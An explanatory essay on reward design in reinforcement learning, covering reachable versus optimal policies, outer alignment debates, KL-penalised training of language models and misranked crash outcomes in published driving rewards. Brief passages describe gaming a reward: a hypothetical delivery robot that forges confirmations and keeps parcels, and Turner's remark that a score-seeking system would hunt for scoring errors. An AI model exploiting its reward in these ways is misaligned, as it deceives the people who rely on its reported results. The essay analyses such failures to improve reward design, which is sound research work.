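# Specifying rewards when training will not find the best policy

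## Why naming the best policy is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error. An engineer writes a rule that scores what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the scores. Writing this rule is called reward specification. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes it as still largely a job for experts, at least where the rule has to reflect people's preferences faithfully. One difficulty is that training seldom finds the behaviour that would score highest, so a rule can give the right behaviour the highest score and still lead to a bad result.

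### The basic terms

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to nearby houses. Its **policy** is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The rule can involve probabilities, such as turning left at a particular corner with probability 0.9. The **reward function** assigns a number to what the robot does at each step. An **episode** is one run, from leaving the depot to the end of the job, and the **return** is the total reward over the episode.

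Reward and return are easy to confuse, and designers make mistakes when they think only about single steps. Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, illustrates this with a robot on a grid of cells, one of which is the goal. If the robot loses one point for every move until it arrives, a twelve-move route has a return of −12, and the shortest route has the highest return. If the designer instead gives one point for each move towards the goal and nothing for any other move, the robot can step away from the goal and back again for ever, gaining a point each time it moves back. A robot that never arrives then gets the highest return.

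Designers usually make later rewards count for less. They choose a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by it once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

A policy's return can also vary by chance, because streets are sometimes blocked and the policy itself may be random. We therefore judge a policy by its expected return, the average return over the episodes it might produce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Under these returns, it ranks above the parked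 car even if nobody would want to ride in it.

The **optimal policy** is the one with the highest expected return (several may tie). A **local optimum** is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy is better. A robot that waits in the depot may be at a local optimum. Rolling a metre out of the door uses battery and delivers nothing, so each small change lowers the return, although making the whole trip would raise it. Many learning algorithms work by small changes, which is one of several reasons they stop short of the optimal policy.

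### Two rewards with the same best policy

Suppose the delivery robot has only four policies: deliver promptly, deliver late, wait in the depot, or rush and break the parcel. The designer has a view of what each is worth and has drafted two reward functions. The last two columns of the table give each policy's expected return under the two reward functions.

| Policy | Worth to the designer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
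|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Late delivery | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Broken parcel | −20 | −20 | 8 |

A designer could plausibly write Reward 2, even though it looks perverse. They might give points for reaching the door on time, take most of them away for lateness, add a few for saving battery, and forget to check the state of the parcel. A robot that rushes and breaks the parcel's contents would then lose very little reward.

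Both drafts rank prompt delivery first, with the same score, so knowing which policy is best does not help choose between them. If the learner fails to find prompt delivery and returns the highest-scoring policy that remains, the designer gets late delivery, worth 6, under Reward 1, but a broken parcel, worth −20, under Reward 2. Reward 2 still gives a worse result if the learner can find only late delivery and waiting, because the robot never leaves the depot, whereas under Reward 1 it delivers late. Of the six pairs that the four policies form, Reward 2 ranks the three that include prompt delivery correctly and the other three backwards.

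How much this matters depends on how often training finds the best policy. Let q be the probability that it finds prompt delivery, and suppose that otherwise it returns the runner-up. The designer can then expect 10q + 6(1 − q) from Reward 1 and 10q − 20(1 − q) from Reward 2. At q = 0.9, these are 9.6 and 7, a tolerable difference. At q = 0.5, they are 8 and −5. If q is below two thirds, the designer would do better on average to leave the robot switched off than to train it with Reward 2. The gap between the two rewards is 26(1 − q), which is zero only if training is certain to find the best policy.

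Published rewards contain mistakes of this kind. Knox and his collaborators examined reward functions from papers on autonomous driving and compared two outcomes, a drive that goes well until a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison ranked the crash higher. Suppose, for example, that a reward gives one point for each stretch of progress and minus one for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while a parked car has a return of 0. A completed drive would earn more than either, so someone who checked only the best policy would miss the mistake. Nine papers from one field are too small a sample to show how common such mistakes are in reward design generally, but they show that researchers trying to write a sensible reward have ranked the worse outcomes in the wrong order.

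### The case for judging a reward by its optimum

There is still a serious argument for looking at the best policy first. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives the best-known version in his account of *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is "intent aligned", meaning roughly that it is trying to do what people want. For reinforcement learning, he explains, performing optimally means following the optimal policy in the environment the system actually encounters. He uses *inner alignment* for the separate question of whether a trained system adopts the objective.

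The definition requires every optimal policy to be acceptable. A reward of zero for everything fails because it makes all policies optimal, including the one that ends with a broken parcel. A reward with two policies tied for first place passes only if both are acceptable. The definition places no condition on how the reward ranks policies that are not optimal, so Reward 1 and Reward 2 both pass if prompt delivery is the aligned policy.

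Hubinger knows that practical training never reaches a perfect score, but he gives reasons for isolating the optimum anyway. People ultimately care whether the trained model is safe, which depends on the objective, the network's architecture and the training algorithm's tendencies, among other things. Studying the objective as a separate research problem requires a test that does not presuppose a particular training method. An exact match with human goals, up to a change of scale, is a standard that practically no objective could meet. Judging an objective by its optimum is a weaker test that can still be stated precisely. He also thinks that good objectives stay useful as machine learning advances, whereas solutions that depend on one architecture become obsolete when it does.

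Hubinger's other reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people or machines optimize hard for it. An objective that works well with today's learners may go wrong with stronger ones. A guarantee about the optimum removes the worry that the measure will stop tracking its target at the extreme, although Hubinger grants that things can still go wrong before a learner gets there.

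The delivery robot could have a fifth policy, forging the customer's confirmation and keeping the parcel, that scores 12 under Reward 1. A weak learner will never discover forgery, so Reward 1 will work well for years. A stronger learner will discover it, and then it won't help that Reward 1 ranks the other four policies correctly. The designer might have foreseen this by asking what the highest-scoring policy looks like.

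### Why training stops short of the optimum

The objection is that the guarantee hardly ever applies. Mathematicians have proved that several algorithms converge to the optimal policy, but the proofs assume a finite list of situations, which the learner can recognise and store in a table with an entry for each. *Characterizing reinforcement learning methods through parameterized learning problems* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2011) surveys 25 practical applications, from backgammon to helicopter control and the treatment of epilepsy. In 15 of them the situations varied continuously, so no table could hold them. Seven of the other ten also replaced the table with an approximation, because the list was too long. Such an approximation often cannot represent the optimal policy, and even when it can, there is seldom a proof that the algorithm will find it.

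Kalyanakrishnan and Stone also point out that in many practical tasks nobody can work out the best achievable performance. To compare learners with optimal behaviour, they had to build an artificial task, a small square grid on which a computer can calculate the best policy directly. On a real task, the designer might see training level off at a return of 7 and be unable to tell whether the maximum is 7 or 70. So even a designer with a guarantee about the optimal policy will usually not know whether it applies to the policy that training produced. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone conclude that in such tasks designers must settle for policies with "high" return, as measured by experiment.

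Kalyanakrishnan and Stone's survey is old, and learners have become far more capable since. Training now finds better policies, and in some games and puzzles these may be close to the best possible. But the newer systems rely on large neural networks, and convergence results rarely extend to networks, as the survey noted.

Muslimani and colleagues object to definitions that rest on optimal policies for a different reason. Some systems keep learning while they are in use, so their performance matters over their whole lifetime, including under every policy they pass through. A robot that starts from late delivery and climbs the order of Reward 2 one place at a time moves to waiting, then to breaking parcels, and only then to prompt delivery. Under Reward 1, late delivery ranks just below prompt delivery, so a robot starting there moves straight to prompt delivery. Both robots end up delivering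 promptly, but the one following Reward 2 breaks many parcels first.

### How much weight the optimum deserves

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan argues for reasoning about optima and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues against it. Filan reasons that if he can think of a strategy that an optimal system would use, a system more competent than he is can think of it too, and training will tend to favour the strategy if it raises the score. Ngo compares reasoning about the limits of intelligence to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. He also notes that breeders have selected dogs for a long time, and in some abstract sense a dog that took over the world would satisfy that selection best, but breeding did not push dogs' motives in that direction. He hopes the extreme optima of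 a reward function will be similarly irrelevant to AI systems, perhaps even to ones significantly more intelligent than people.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Filan's argument concerns systems that could take over the world if they tried, and dogs could not. Ngo also thinks that designers still need to consider optimisation. In the same conversation, he criticises other researchers for proposals that redirect the pressure of training but still let it cause the same problem by another route. He and Filan disagree about how far that pressure will push a given system, and neither offers a measurement. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists among its open questions how the errors from a faulty specification depend on the amount of optimisation.

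Alex Turner goes further than Ngo. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that an objective does not have to be safe at its optimum, because its function in training is to shape the network, as a chisel shapes a statue without resembling it. He thinks a system that cared about high scores for their own sake would look for errors in the scoring. If he is right, a faithful ranking is no guarantee either, since what a network learns from a reward may differ from what the reward measures. The designer would still have to predict which policies a given set of rewards will produce, and knowing which policy is best would help little with that.

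Focusing on the optimum can also raise strange questions. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* considers the worry that a perfect predictor might act on the possibility that it is in a simulation, and notes that if a definition counted this as a failure, almost nothing would be outer aligned. Other writers define the problem without mentioning an optimum. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes says outer misalignment occurs when a system receives positive reward for behaviour contrary to what the programmer wanted, or negative reward for behaviour the programmer did want. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo asks whether wrong rewards during training were the main cause of the misbehaviour, and whether better ones would have prevented it. Knox requires a perfectly aligned reward to rank outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people concerned. Reward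 2 passes Hubinger's test but fails under the other three definitions.

A designer can follow both positions. Hubinger's test is worth applying when a learner might come close to the optimum, or when stronger learners will later train on the same reward. For the designer's current learner, how the reward ranks the policies below the best one matters more, and the test does not constrain that ranking.

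The designer must then choose a reward knowing that training will probably return an imperfect policy. The first step is to identify the **reachable policies**, those that a particular learner is likely to return given its starting point and training budget. The designer then ranks these from best to worst. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats such a ranking as a different kind of task from a set of acceptable behaviours. A ranking constrains the reward function more, so the designer next has to check that some reward function can express it. The designer then sets the sizes of the rewards and penalties, which determine how the policy fares when outcomes are uncertain, and chooses whether to train on this reward or on one that gives the learner more guidance. A walking robot and a language model that is learning to be polite make good test cases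 because they are likely to fail in very different ways. Finally, the designer has to test the reward and revise it as the learner improves and new policies become reachable.

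## Working out which policies the learner will return

To list the reachable policies, a designer has to know how the learner improves. Robots and language models often learn by **policy gradient** methods, in which the learner tries something, compares the result with what the policy usually gets, and makes that behaviour more or less likely. This procedure, how far ahead the learner plans, and the capacity of its network all limit which policies training can reach.

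### The learner reinforces only what it tries

A policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, which in a neural network are the strengths of the connections. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy responds to situation x with behaviour y. After trying y, the learner updates its parameters as follows:

θ ← θ + α · A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that increases the probability of y fastest, and α is a small step size. A(x, y) is the **advantage**, which measures how much better y did than the policy's average in that situation. If y did worse than average, the advantage is negative and the update makes y less likely.

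The y in this formula always comes from the policy itself, so the update contains no term for a behaviour until the policy tries it. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million is tried about once in a million attempts. Its probability can change before then, because the same parameters govern everything the policy does and reinforcing one behaviour may also make similar ones more likely, but the update does not depend on whether the untried behaviour is any good.

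In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) work through the extreme case for language models. They use GRPO, a common policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer in a group of eight is right, the right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the parameters, so the model learns nothing from the questions it is least able to answer.

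### How a robot gets stuck in the depot

The same update can trap the delivery robot at a local optimum. Suppose that its trip has ten stretches, that each costs 0.5 in battery, and that a delivery earns 15, so that a complete trip has a return of 10. Before each stretch the robot carries on with probability p and otherwise gives up, which ends the episode. Without discounting, its expected return is

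15p¹⁰ − 0.5(p + p² + … + p¹⁰)

A robot that always carries on gets 10, and one that never leaves gets 0. In between, the return falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.67, then climbs. A robot that starts at p = 0.5 therefore learns to give up sooner and sooner until it stays in the depot. One that starts at p = 0.7 learns to deliver, although its initial expected return is lower (−0.71 against −0.48), so the starting return is a poor guide to where training will end.

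This calculation assumes that the learner knows the exact slope, but a real learner estimates it from a limited number of attempts. At p = 0.5 the robot reaches the door once in 1,024 trips, so a hundred practice trips will probably include no delivery. Even at p = 0.7, a batch of twenty trips has a 56% chance of containing none, in which case the robot learns only that driving uses battery. Two robots with the same reward and the same starting policy can learn different policies because one happened to make a delivery early. A walking robot can learn to stand still for a similar reason, since its first attempts at a step end in a fall.

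Some systems also plan by simulating the consequences of an action before choosing it. A robot that looks only five stretches ahead predicts penalties totalling 2.5 and no delivery, so it stays put unless it can estimate the rewards beyond that point. Researchers have tried changing the reward to compensate for short planning horizons. Heavy discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. With γ = 0.8, the complete trip has a return of about −0.2, so waiting becomes the optimal policy.

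A network may also be unable to represent the best policy, or may lack the information that the policy requires. *On Learning with Imperfect Representations* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2011) lists 20 practical applications, and in 11 of them the system could observe only part of its situation. A robot footballer with a narrow field of view and no memory has to act the same way in two situations that look the same to it, even if the best move differs. More practice helps with behaviour that is merely rare, but it doesn't let the robot see more. Many learners also estimate the return from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone point out that the usual bounds on the loss from errors in these estimates are proportional to the approximation error and to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the guarantee ten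 times weaker, and the designer typically doesn't know the approximation error.

### What a KL penalty does to a language model

A language model that undergoes reinforcement learning already writes fluent text. Designers call this starting point the **reference model** and often add a **KL penalty**, a cost for moving the new model's output probabilities away from the reference model's. For a given prompt, with reward r(y) for output y, training then aims to maximise

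Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes several current algorithms as optimising variants of this objective, although its β is the inverse of the one here.

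The problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the best policy under the penalty, and it gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

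Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer to a hard question. Excellent answers have a reward of 1.0, but the reference model almost never gives one. Decent answers have a reward of 0.7 and are fairly common. The rest are useless.

| Kind of answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 88% |
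| Decent | 0.30 | 0.7 | 99.1% | 12% |
| Useless | 0.6999 | 0 | 0.2% | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.0001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 for excellent answers, 0.30 × e⁷ ≈ 329 for decent ones and 0.7 for useless ones, so decent answers take 99% of the total. Excellent answers get so little weight because they start out so rare. A model that always gave them would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.0001) ≈ 9.2 and a penalty of 0.92, leaving 0.08 of its reward. One that always gave decent answers would have a penalty of 0.12, leaving 0.58. At β = 0.03, the same two policies would have 0.72 and 0.66 left. Excellent answers become the most probable kind when β falls below about 0.037, so changing β can change which policy training aims for even when the reward stays the same.

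Training moves toward this result but may not reach it. If the learner samples eight answers each time it sees the question, an excellent one will appear in about one visit out of 1,250. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner has a separate parameter for each kind of answer. The average policy gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.21 at the start. That product is 0.147 for decent answers and 0.00008 for excellent ones, a ratio of about 1,900 to 1. So even at β = 0.03, the learner is likely to spend a long time giving decent answers, and the training budget may run out before it learns to give excellent ones.

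### Whether training takes a model beyond its starting point

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a language model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared base models with versions trained on rewards that a program can check, across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds.

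One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO and no KL penalty. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On problems held back for testing, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model was far more likely to solve a typical problem on the first attempt, but it failed to solve some problems in 256 attempts that the base model could solve in that many.

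Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The base model had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved problems that the base model could not. They attribute the limit to the way policy gradients sample, because the space of possible texts is so large that almost any text far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward.

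This effect can occur without a KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell well below its level without the penalty. At β = 0.001, the formula above would put almost all the probability on excellent answers, however rare they were at the start. These runs seem to have been limited by which answers the model sampled.

The main reply came from Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed a longer training recipe called ProRL. Wu and colleagues describe it as GRPO with a KL penalty, periodic replacement of the reference model, and other measures to keep the model exploring. Liu and colleagues argued that the narrowing appears only in specialised domains where the base model has already had plenty of training, and that reinforcement learning can add a great deal elsewhere.

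Wu and colleagues, a team that includes Liu and three other developers of ProRL, then tested two ProRL models question by question, allowing thousands of attempts on many of the tasks. The later model and its base model both solved 2,388 questions. The later model also solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Chance alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses. These figures give some support to the developers' claim about domains, since newly solved questions made up 3.6% of the later model's successes outside mathematics, against 0.7% within it. Even outside mathematics, though, the later model lost 113 questions and gained 39.

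The same tests show that training can change a policy greatly without making any new problem solvable. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model succeeded at the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for the base model, which is a large difference to someone who will use only one answer. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved everything. On a task that involves counting legs, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt (28% against 4%) but worse with 1,024 (30% against 40%).

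Other experiments suggest that a model can learn new combinations of old skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of biographies so that no answer could come from earlier training. Some questions required a model to recall facts it had learned, others required it to use facts supplied in the prompt, and the hardest required both. A small model that had practised the two skills separately improved greatly when reinforcement learning rewarded it for combining them, even on types of relationship absent from its training questions. Models without both skills did not generalise to these relationships. The model with both skills already answered 24% of questions about them correctly before reinforcement learning began, so it had some successes to reinforce.

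Cai and colleagues changed what the model could sample. They found problems that it rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it a few worked solutions from a teacher model, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve, 226 became solvable. The effect of ordinary training varied widely. It raised one model from 12.2% to 36.7% on a set of thirty competition problems and lowered another from 73.6% to 55.4% on a larger set. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for a different remedy, in which the model deliberately looks for novel and varied answers.

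As a working assumption, designers can expect that without outside demonstrations or deliberate exploration, training will return policies that mostly do things the reference model already does now and then, but in very different proportions. Reinforcement learning does seem to add something new sometimes, given the 48 new solutions and the results with combined skills. I am less confident in the working assumption for the largest systems, because these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly problems with a single checkable answer.

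### The pull towards the starting model

Even among policies that do equally well, training tends to favour some over others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

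How much a model forgot depended largely on how far its outputs on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language model experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods to find out why reinforcement learning moved models less. The two that learned from the model's own outputs kept it close to the starting model, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. The two that learned from outside examples moved it further.

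They also prove a version of this result for a simplified case. If there are finitely many outputs, every reward is 0 or 1, and the available policies form a convex set (any mixture of two available policies is also available), then under some further technical conditions policy gradient training converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. When every policy is available, this policy is the starting model with its failures removed and its successes kept in their original proportions. The formula for π* gives the same policy in the limit as β shrinks towards zero.

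Training with a pass mark can therefore favour some passing answers over others. If the designer gave a reward of 1 to both excellent and decent answers, the successful policy closest to the reference model would give decent ones 99.97% of the time, because the reference model produces them 3,000 times as often as excellent ones. The theorem does not cover graded rewards, and real networks may not meet its conditions. Still, when several outcomes earn the same reward, the designer should expect the one that the starting model already favours.

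### Listing the likely outcomes

The designer can now list the policies the learner is likely to return. This requires a draft reward, because the policy a learner ends up with depends on the rewards it receives during training. If the reward later changes substantially, the designer should redo the list.

A good first step is to train several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial parameters and the random choices during training. The robot that started at p = 0.7 shows why one run is not enough. If one run in five ends in a particular way, the designer has about a 33% chance of not seeing that ending in five runs, and about an 11% chance in ten. The designer should watch the episodes or read the outputs as well as check the returns, because quite different behaviours can earn the same return.

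Checkpoints, the copies of the policy saved during training, also belong on the list. Any of them could become the final policy if the budget shrinks or someone stops the run early, and later ones can be worse in some respects. Wu and colleagues followed a small language model through 300 steps of training on mathematics. On a set of 675 olympiad problems, the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 88% to under 80%, so some early checkpoints could solve problems that the final model could not.

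For a language model, the easiest way to find candidates is to sample from the reference model. Cai and colleagues drew up to 256 answers to each question, with three seeds, and sorted the questions by how many attempts the model needed before its first success. A designer can do the same for any outcome that matters, such as an evasive answer or an invented fact, and then multiply each outcome's frequency by exp(reward/β) to see which ones the penalised objective favours. An outcome that never appears in 256 samples could still have a probability of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That can be enough for the objective to favour it, because at β = 0.03 a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

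Since samples miss rare outcomes, the designer should also write some degenerate policies by hand and score them with the draft reward. A robot might stand still, end the episode at once, repeat a single movement, or circle back to collect the same reward again. A language model might return nothing, copy the question, or give the same reply to every prompt. These policies are simple, so a learner could easily find them by chance. For a language model with a KL penalty, the designer can also use the formula to work out how rare such an output would have to be to do no harm. If it scored 0.3 more than the decent answers in the table, it would overtake them at β = 0.1 once its reference probability exceeded about 1.5%. At β = 0.03, a probability of 0.0014% would be enough.

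The designer can then merge near-duplicates into a short list of distinct outcomes, noting where each came from and how often it appeared. A degenerate policy that earns a high return under the draft reward should stay on the list even if no training run has produced it yet.

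## Ranking the likely outcomes

The designer now has a short list of outcomes that training might produce, most of them imperfect, and has to rank them. Ranking them by how closely they resemble the ideal can fail, because the ideal may not show which shortcomings matter more. Suppose an expert builds block towers that are always both tall and stable, but a robot learning the job can manage only one or the other. One employer might want height, for a display that only has to stand for a minute, and another might want a tower that survives a knock. Both would be delighted with the expert's towers, so those towers don't show which quality matters more to either employer. Similarly, an expert who never has to trade quality for speed doesn't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

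Copying the expert can also make things worse. Suppose the expert stacks quickly and the tower stands 99 times in 100. The robot is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. It would do best to stack slowly, but the expert never does that. A robot that learns by imitation is therefore more likely to stack quickly and fail, which the expert does once in a hundred tries.

### Why resemblance to the ideal misleads

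Economics has a version of this problem. An economy must meet several conditions to be at its best, such as prices that match marginal costs in every industry. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. For example, if nobody can break up a monopoly in one industry, forcing prices down to marginal cost everywhere else may leave people worse off.

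The clumsy robot fits this pattern. Let v be its speed and s its steadiness, both between 0 and 1, and suppose its work is worth

v − 2(1 − s)v²

The second term is the loss from fallen blocks. For a perfectly steady builder (s = 1), this loss is zero, so full speed is best and is worth 1. For a robot with s = 0.5, the formula becomes v − v², so full speed is worth 0 and half speed is worth 0.25. A robot that matches the expert's speed therefore does worse than a slower one that resembles the expert less.

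This depends on speed and steadiness affecting each other. If the work were worth v + s, full speed would be best for every builder, and the designer could safely copy the ideal one feature at a time. Lipsey and Lancaster also assumed a measure of welfare that already ranks every state of the economy. Their theorem is a reason not to rank outcomes by how closely they resemble the ideal, but it doesn't establish where the ranking should come from.

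In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that a description of a perfectly just society does not tell people how to compare two unjust ones. Being sure that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Similarity to the best option doesn't settle the choice either, because an option can closely resemble the best one and still be much less valuable. A person who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a blend of the two, even though the blend contains some red wine and the white contains none.

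Sen's argument applies when the designer knows the ideal only from examples or a description. It has less force when the designer has a measure that picks out the ideal, because the same measure may rank everything else. If a robot should reach its goal in as few moves as possible, a route of 14 moves is better than one of 20. But such measures often can't rank failures. Counting the moves to the goal can't rank two robots that never arrive, even if one is upside down in a ditch and the other is safe in the depot.

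### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

Driving is a good test of published rewards, because almost everyone would rank the basic outcomes in the same order. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) compares a car that arrives, a car that stays parked, and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. It presumes that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rank the three in that order.

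They surveyed 19 papers and reconstructed the reward functions of ten, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers had described its learning problem thoroughly. A crash seemed to be impossible in one of the ten, which left nine to test. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash above the parked car. The table gives the undiscounted returns for six of the nine.

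| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, first reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City streets, second reward | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City streets, third reward | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Road junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The first reward gives one point per metre of progress and a small bonus for gaining speed. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for progress and 3 for speed, and loses about 2. Shortening the route doesn't fix the ranking, because crashing still has a positive return.

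The second reward goes wrong for another reason. A parked car loses about 17 points for every second that it fails to match the desired speed, or about 6,000 points over the six-minute time limit. The points it earns for keeping its distance from other vehicles make up less than half of that loss. The penalty for a collision is only 50 points. Each term may seem sensible on its own, since cars should keep up with traffic and avoid collisions, but in total a crash scores far higher than staying parked.

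These returns depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, but Knox and colleagues expect the order to stay the same under other reasonable assumptions. One of the seven failures deserves less weight because it came from a racing video game, where crashes don't injure anyone. The researchers did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the group of ten, but after reading those papers' rewards, they suspected that a similar proportion would fail.

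### Why the ranking has to cover mixtures

The last two rewards in the table rank the three outcomes correctly, so comparing single trips reveals no problem with them. But a policy usually produces a mixture of outcomes, such as arriving on 95% of trips and crashing on 5%, and a ranking of single outcomes doesn't determine how to rank mixtures. In the earlier driving example, a car that crashed on one trip in ten still ranked above a parked one, with an expected return of 4 against 0. If a crash counted −500 instead of −50, the car's expected return would be −41 and it should stay parked, even though a crash ranks last under both penalties.

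One way to examine this is to look for the **indifference point**, here the success rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Write G for the return of an outcome and p for the probability of arriving. At the indifference point,

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

and so

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

For the road junction, p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835. Driving through the junction therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than about 16.5% of its attempts.

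Knox and colleagues converted such probabilities into distances. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, or about 5.06 at the junction, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 20 metres, or 0.11 km, per crash. For the crowd of pedestrians, p is 0.9617, which gives about 25 successful trips of 40 metres per crash, or 1.02 km. (This result matches a crash return of about −2,342, which follows from the penalty formula quoted in the article, but not the return of −515.71 that the article prints.) The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than staying parked even when every trip ends in a crash.

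For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers of various ages travel per crash reported to the police. Even the stricter of the two rewards, the one for driving through a crowd, favours driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. That estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. Junctions and crowds are also more dangerous than an average stretch of road, and many small collisions go unreported. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

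The result also depends on the time limit, which few designers would think of as part of a ranking. The junction task has a limit of 20 seconds, and a parked car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second until time runs out. In a version of the task where other objects blocked the car's view, the limit was 60 seconds. A parked car would then have a return of −3 instead of −1, and p would fall to 0.65, so a car that crashed on a third of its crossings would still beat one that stayed put. The longer limit therefore makes the ranking favor riskier driving, even though poor visibility is a reason for more caution.

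A severe crash penalty can lead a car that drives badly to learn not to move. This is a problem with how to train the car, not a reason to make the penalty lenient, because people's view of how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives.

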